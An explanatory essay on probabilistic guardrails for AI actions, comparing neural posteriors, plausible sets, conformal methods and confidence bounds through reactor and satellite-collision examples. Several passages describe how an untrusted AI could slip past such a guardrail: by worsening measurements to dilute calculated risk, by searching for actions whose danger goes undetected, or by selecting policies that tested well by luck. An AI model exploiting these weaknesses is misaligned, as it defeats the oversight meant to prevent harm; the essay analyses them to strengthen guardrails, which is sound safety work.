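A neural posterior can be overconfident, meaning it concentrates on too few theories. Evidence for this comes from simulation-based inference, where scientists have a simulator but no formula for the probability of the data. In 2022, Joeri Hermans and colleagues reported that all the widely used methods they tested, both neural and older, could produce overconfident posteriors. Regions meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it less often.

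An ordinary training score may not reveal such an error. In the reactor example, suppose a network gives the hidden crack a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 and adds the missing 0.009 to the probability that the vessel is sound.

| | Exact posterior | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hidden crack | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Average training penalty | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| Posterior predictive probability of harm | 0.0038 | 0.0020 |
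| Plausible-set bound with α = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The penalty rises by only 4%, but the average risk falls by nearly half and the plausible-set bound falls by a factor of 20. Training rewards accuracy in common cases, but a guardrail depends on accuracy in rare ones. LawZero requires a training objective whose only optimum is the true posterior. This rules out a wrong target, but training can still leave a small error of this kind.

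Hermans and colleagues found that averaging several separately trained networks made the posteriors more reliable. Averaging can help because one network may give weight to a theory that another leaves out. But more networks take more compute, and all of them can make the same mistake. Another remedy is conformal calibration, which widens a network's answers until they contain the truth at a chosen rate on test cases.

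A guardrail can also correct the weights that the network gives to theories. It samples theories from the network, calculates their exact scores and gives more weight to those the network produces too rarely. In the example, each sample of the crack would count ten times as much as the network's probability implies. This correction works only for theories that appear in the sample. If the network gives the crack a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples don't include it.

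### The search for a cautious theory

Even a perfect sampler has this problem when the guardrail takes the worst case. Suppose it draws 100 theories from the reactor's exact posterior. The probability that none is the hidden crack is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In those cases the highest estimate is almost always the worn seal's 0.01, and the crack's 0.20 is missed. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' warning that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

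The number of samples needed grows as the dangerous theory becomes less probable:

| Posterior of the dangerous theory | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | About 300 |
| 0.001 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | About 30,000 |

Three hundred samples is a small number, but finding a theory at the limit for α would take nearly 10³² samples in the earlier example, where the true theory takes 100 bits to describe. Simple sampling is therefore infeasible when α is low enough to make the guarantee strong.

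A guardrail can do better by sampling theories in proportion to their posterior multiplied by the probability of harm they give the action. For the reactor, these products, which the cautious-theory rule also uses, are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.002, so each sample has a 53% chance of being the crack theory. Five samples would miss it only about 2% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related technique, sampling at a low "temperature", which exaggerates differences between scores. For example, squaring the three products would raise the crack theory's chance to 71%.

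This needs a sampler that takes the proposed action into account, since the dangerous theory may differ from one action to another. The guardrail must then check that the theory belongs to the plausible set. It can use the scores from Bayes' rule without knowing their total over all theories, because the test only compares a theory's score with the combined scores of the theories at least as probable. With α = 0.016, the crack theory's score of 1 is below the threshold of 0.016 × 100 = 1.6, so it is excluded. If the search had missed the sound-vessel theory, the combined score would be 10, the threshold would be 0.16, and the crack theory would be included. Missing a more probable theory therefore makes the guardrail more cautious, while missing the dangerous theory makes it less cautious.

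A plausible theory that predicts harm is a good reason to block an action, and the theory's score is relatively easy to check. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the action is safe, because the search may have missed it. The supermartingale certificates in ARIA's plans don't have this weakness, because each one covers every distribution in a credal set. There may be no certificate for a limit tight enough to be useful, but if the search for one fails, the guardrail can block the action.

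### Neural networks that output sets

Neural networks can also return credal sets directly. The simplest method is to train several networks and take the lowest and highest probabilities they give. If five networks estimate the probability of a release at 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.015, the interval is 0.002 to 0.015. A query takes five passes instead of one, and a single event requires no search over corners.

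A network can instead learn to output the two limits. In 2024, Kaizheng Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers to give a lower and an upper probability for each class, using a training method that allows for future data to differ from past data. They averaged the intervals from several of these networks. In their tests, the combined networks were more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary groups of networks, and better at detecting when an image was unlike the training data.

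Image classification is an easier test than the one a guardrail faces, because researchers can check the answers on thousands of labelled examples, which they can't do for an upper limit on the harm from an untried action at a reactor. Five networks trained on the same clean inspection records could all miss the crack. Their interval would take little compute, but it would be narrow and wrong.

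## Can guarantees on error rates replace both?

If five networks all miss the crack, they will agree, so only comparing their answers with what happens at real plants could expose the mistake. Frequentist statistics uses such comparisons to guarantee that a procedure gives a wrong answer in at most a stated share of cases, such as 5%, whatever the truth is and whatever anyone believed beforehand. A guardrail with that guarantee would need neither a prior nor a credal set.

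### Counting runs without harm

Suppose a process completes *n* independent runs without a release, and every run has the same unknown probability *p* of one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true probability is above the bound, a record this clean had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

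For the process with 1,000 safe runs, the bound is 0.003, which lies between the two engineers' figures of 0.001 and 0.02. The engineer with the lower figure assumed that only two rates were possible. The other engineer would object that the rate isn't fixed. If it varies from run to run, 0.003 bounds the average rate over the past 1,000 runs, and the next run could be much more dangerous.

| Harm probability to rule out | Safe runs needed for 95% confidence | Time at one run a day |
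|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | Two months |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | 8 years |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 8,200 years |

A thousand identical plants could finish the last test in about eight years if none had a release. A single release would raise the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million.

Bayesians face the same limit. If they start by treating all values of *p* as equally likely, their 95% bound after *n* safe runs is about 3/(n + 1). Any method that gets to one in a million with less data has to use knowledge from outside the record. Engineers often do this by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. If a release requires two shut-off valves to fail, about 3,000 tests of each valve without a failure are enough to bound each probability at 0.001. Multiplying the bounds gives one in a million, with 90% assurance that both bounds are right. But this works only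 if the valves fail independently, which is a claim about how the plant works, so the engineers still need a world model.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can put error limits on any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

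Suppose a network forecasts the peak pressure of each run, and engineers have records of 99 runs that they didn't use to train it. They sort these runs by how far the actual pressure exceeded the forecast. If the 95th smallest excess is 0.4 bar, they add 0.4 bar to the next forecast. The next run's excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being above 0.4 bar. This error rate holds even if the network is poor, though the margin will then be wide.

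Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. The user has a setting λ that makes a system more cautious, and the loss must never increase as λ rises. If the loss is never more than *B*, the method chooses the least cautious setting for which

(total loss in *n* past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target

The extra *B* allows for the new case, which might have the largest possible loss. The expected loss in the new case is then no higher than the target.

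A guardrail could use this to set its strictness. The loss would be 1 if the guardrail allows an action that causes harm and 0 otherwise, with a target of 0.005. The developers need 999 past proposals with known outcomes.

| Strictness | Harmful actions allowed | (Harmful actions + 1)/1,000 | Within 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 0.013 | No |
| Medium | 6 | 0.007 | No |
| High | 4 | 0.005 | Yes |
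| Very high | 1 | 0.002 | Yes |

The method sets how high a proposal's estimated risk must be for the guardrail to block it. The target error rate is a share of all proposals, including those the guardrail blocks. If the guardrail allows only one proposal in a hundred, half of the allowed actions could be harmful without exceeding a target of 0.5%.

For a target of one in a million, the extra 1 in the numerator means that the developers need at least 999,999 past cases, even if none was harmful. With fewer, the method defaults to the most cautious setting. That minimum is a third of the 3 million runs that a confidence bound needs, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the past data as well as the new case, so an unlucky set of past data can produce a setting that is too lax.

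A test by Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrates the difference. They used 1,000 images of gut polyps to calibrate a network that marks diseased pixels, aiming to miss at most 10% of those pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the rate must have been above 10% in many splits. An October 2026 paper, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, shows how to make such methods less conservative, but it still assumes exchangeable data and a fixed prediction model.

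### Bounds that hold at all times

An engineer who recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every run, and stops testing when the bound looks good, can be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance for the bound to be wrong. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all valid together with probability at least 95%, so the guarantee holds whenever the engineer stops.

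One way to build a confidence sequence uses Ville's inequality, the result behind scientist AI's plausible set. The method uses a forecaster that averages the predictions of all possible fixed rates, with equal prior weights. It rules out a rate once the forecaster's probability for the whole record is at least 20 times the record's probability under that rate. The true rate has at most a 1/20 chance of ever being ruled out. After 1,000 safe runs, the highest remaining rate is about 0.0099, roughly three times the ordinary bound. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 20 million safe runs.

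Bengio and colleagues have therefore proved a frequentist result about a Bayesian quantity. Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the true theory, whether or not that theory was drawn from the prior. A designer with a badly chosen prior still gets the guarantee, as long as the true theory's prior probability is above α/δ.

The result about the posterior also offers a way to avoid choosing α. The guardrail could keep every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always passes this test, and nobody needs to know its prior. For the reactor with δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.0167 for each theory, so the crack theory is excluded and the bound is 0.01, as before. The drawback with a long list of theories is that copies of the true theory with an added exception, like the one about valve 7, pass whenever the true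 theory does, however small their priors. The plausible set at least excludes the most elaborate of these copies.

### The average case and the case at hand

In the hot-day example, 10,000 days with 30 releases give a 95% confidence bound of about 0.0041 on the average daily rate. The bound is valid for a day chosen at random, but on a hot day the true risk is 0.20, nearly 50 times higher. A conformal set with 95% coverage could also fail on every hot day, because only 1% of days are hot.

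Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* about regions meant to contain a satellite's true position. Even if 99% of such regions contain it over many repetitions, we can't infer anything from that about whether a particular one does. Bengio and colleagues' bound had the same weakness in the exploding bandit when α was large.

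Engineers who suspect that heat matters can calibrate separately for hot days. But 10,000 days include only about 100 hot ones, so even a perfect record on those days would give a bound of 0.03. There are no records for a pressure that nobody has tried.

A change in conditions can make even the average wrong, and the old records contain no sign that one is coming. If hot days become ten times as common, the average rate rises to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0209, five times the bound.

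An agent that chooses its actions based on the test results causes a different problem. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate policies, each with a harm probability of 0.05 per run, and tests each one 100 times. About six will show no harm by luck, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.006, and each of those six will have a 95% confidence bound of 0.03. If the agent picks one of them, the bound is certain to be too low. The 95% guarantee still holds across all 1,000 policies, since the bound is too low for only about 37 of them (those with no harm or one harm in 100 tests), but the agent selects from those 37.

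Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that earlier conformal methods could give valid prediction sets for a fixed policy, but that the guarantee no longer holds when those sets are used to select a policy. For agents that begin with a policy known to be safe, they propose restoring the guarantee by reweighting the safe policy's data according to how much more or less often the new policy would take each action.

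For example, suppose the safe policy flushes the cooling pipes at half pressure 90% of the time and at full pressure 10% of the time. In 1,000 flushes, 9 of the 900 at half pressure and 5 of the 100 at full pressure caused minor harm. A new policy would use each pressure half the time, so each full-pressure flush counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each half-pressure flush 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The estimated harm rate is (9 × 0.56 + 5 × 5)/1,000, or about 0.03, and most of it comes from the five harmful flushes at full pressure.

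The method limits how large these weights can become. It starts from the safe policy and moves towards the new one, stopping before the estimated risk, plus a correction, exceeds the user's limit. An action the safe policy never takes would need an infinite weight, so the agent can't take it either. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate limits sometimes improved results, because the agent tried fewer designs that couldn't work.

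| Method | Main assumption | If conditions change | If the agent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | Independent runs with one fixed rate | Covers only the old rate | Can fail if the agent selects what tested well |
| Conformal prediction and risk control | Exchangeable cases and a fixed model | The error rate can exceed the target | Selection by the agent breaks exchangeability |
| Conformal policy control | A known safe policy and a stable environment | The guarantee can fail | Allows for the agent's change of policy |
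| Confidence sequence over theories | The true theory is on the list | Holds if the true theory includes the change | Holds if the true theory covers the agent's actions |

The method in the last row is the most robust, but only because it again assumes realizability. The other methods don't need a list of theories because they assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

### When worse data make a collision look less likely

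The strongest frequentist criticism of posteriors comes from the analysis of satellite collision risk. When two objects are about to pass close to each other, analysts estimate their relative position and calculate the probability of a collision. Operators commonly consider a manoeuvre if that probability is above one in 10,000.

Suppose the objects collide if their centres come within 10 metres, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the errors in the two relevant directions are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the analysts have a uniform prior for the position, the collision probability is

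1 − exp(−10²/(2σ²))

| Standard deviation of the error | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0.86 |
| 10 metres | 0.39 |
| 100 metres | 0.005 |
| 1,000 metres | 0.00005 |

In the last row, the probability is below the threshold even though the best estimate is a direct hit. Any other estimate would give an even lower probability, so with data this poor the operators would never manoeuvre. Analysts call this probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, argue that it is one case of a much wider problem.

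Part of the cause is geometric, because random errors in two directions usually make the estimated miss distance too large. Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on course for a direct hit, with an error of 100 metres. In 2% of cases, the calculated collision probability was below one in 10,000. An operator who used that figure as a threshold, expecting to miss at most one collision in 10,000, would have missed 200 times as many.

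The false confidence theorem covers any method that spreads probability over a continuous range of possibilities without concentrating it infinitely at any point. For any confidence level and any frequency, both below 100%, the method will give some false proposition at least that much confidence at least that often. The proof uses a circle around the true value, so small that the posterior almost never gives the circle more than, say, 5% probability. The proposition "the value is outside this circle" is false, but it almost always gets at least 95%.

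Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, say that the mere existence of false propositions built in this way is no cause for concern, but that some propositions of practical importance are affected. The worst cases in their examples involve a quantity that depends non-linearly on several unknowns, such as a ratio. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, shows that, roughly, the problem affects propositions that place the truth outside a convex region. "No collision" is one of these, because it places the other object outside a disc. "No explosion" could be another, if an explosion requires the combination of temperature and pressure to lie within a small region. Martin admits that most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously.

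Dilution is a danger for a guardrail that averages over theories, because poor sensors can lower the calculated risk. An untrusted AI might then get an action approved by making the measurements worse. A guardrail that uses the plausible set doesn't have this weakness. If each possible position is a theory, noisier data leave more positions in the set, and at least one of them is likely to mean a collision, so the guardrail blocks the action.

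### Beliefs that need not add up to one

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite add up to 1. If the data are too poor to support "collision", the rest of the probability must go to "no collision", even though the data don't support that either. They favour imprecise beliefs, which can give low support to both.

A confidence region provides such a belief in the form of the credal set of all distributions that give the region a probability of at least 0.95. If the region lies entirely outside the collision disc, the lower probability of "no collision" is 0.95. If it lies partly inside the disc, the probability of a collision could be anything from 0 to 1, and if it lies wholly inside, anything from 0.95 to 1. The region fails to contain the true value at most 5% of the time, so a false proposition gets a lower probability of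 0.95 at most 5% of the time. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the region overlaps the disc will therefore miss at most 5% of the real collisions.

Conformal sets can also be read as credal sets. If a 95% conformal set for tomorrow's pressure includes no dangerous value, the upper probability of harm is 0.05. Otherwise it is 1. This credal set can't give a harm bound below the method's error rate, and it is valid only on average over cases.

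Kosoy also describes infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of Bayesian and frequentist ideas. It keeps priors and updates, but also offers long-run guarantees. Frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency, but real sequences may have no limit. In the earlier sequence of one head, two tails, four heads and so on, the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Kosoy replaces the single limit with the convex hull of all the values the frequency keeps returning to, which here is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3.

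In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept the criticism of the usual satellite calculation but see no need for imprecise beliefs. They use a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but has correct coverage by design. In one of their examples, the collision distance is 2, the measured distance is 5 and the error is 2.5. Their method gives a collision a confidence of 0.22, while the posterior gives it a probability below 0.05. In simulations with a true distance of 1.99, just within the collision distance, their method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the data sets, however noisy they were.

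However, they can't get the distribution for the distance from the one for the position. They have to derive it separately, from how measured distances vary. A guardrail built this way would need a new derivation for every kind of harm, whereas a single posterior or credal set can be used for any question about the same theories.

### The reply from NASA and the Bayesians

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman, analysts who work with NASA, tested how much of a burden the cautious rule would be. They examined about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft. The table shows how many would have required action under each of three rules. The "highest probability" rule shrinks the assumed error until the collision probability reaches its peak.

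| Time before closest approach | Ordinary collision probability | Highest probability | Overlap with 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The overlap rule would have required six to ten times as many manoeuvres as the ordinary one. Manoeuvres use fuel, interrupt scientific work and can go wrong. Hejduk and colleagues point out that about 95% of the debris large enough to end a mission is too small to track, and that operators launch satellites anyway. They recommend keeping the ordinary collision probability.

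They compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows nothing about where the cars are should still think it unlikely that they are side by side. Replies to a forum post, *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, make the same argument about satellites. Collisions are rare, so a low probability is the right answer for someone with almost no data. Better data is still preferable, because it would give a higher probability when a collision is coming and a lower one when it isn't.

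Both sides calculate correctly but count different errors. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the prior probability of a collision in a typical close approach at around one in a million. An operator who ignored every warning would miss every real collision, but only about one approach in a million would end in one. Following the overlap rule instead would let the operator catch at least 95% of the collisions, but would require a great many needless manoeuvres.

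Some evidence also supports the cautious procedure. Carpenter and colleagues made two versions of each of 19,317 recorded encounters, one moved onto a collision course and one that remained a miss. A frequentist test of the miss distance separated collisions from misses better than the collision probability did, so an operator could have fewer false alarms for the same share of undetected collisions.

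I would trust the Bayesian reply for debris, which doesn't aim at anything.

An untrusted AI, however, may search for exactly those actions whose danger the guardrail can't detect. The rate of harm from past actions is then a poor prior for whether its next proposal will cause harm.

### What a forecasting record can show

Another way to justify a single probability is to check the forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The writer Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on standard questions, citing results from the ForecastBench benchmark and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. General-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

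This is a reason to take an AI's estimate seriously when similar events happen often. But a guardrail has to predict what will happen if the AI takes a certain action, which is a conditional question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

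Forecasts of rare harms are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a probability of one in a million, when the true probability is one in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, which would make the forecaster's record look perfect. Under the squared penalty for inaccuracy described earlier, the mistake raises the average penalty per question by only about one hundred-millionth of a point. By the 3/n rule, supporting the forecaster's figure would take about 3 million questions without an event.

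Good forecasters can also fail together on unfamiliar subjects. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that they share a mistake, which averaging their forecasts can't remove.

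There is no record against which to check error rates for an unprecedented catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert with evidence of 0.25 for and 0.75 against would give a probability of 0.25, but so might one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 left over as ignorance. A calibration score can't distinguish these two experts, but a guardrail that used upper probabilities would set a harm bound of 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second.
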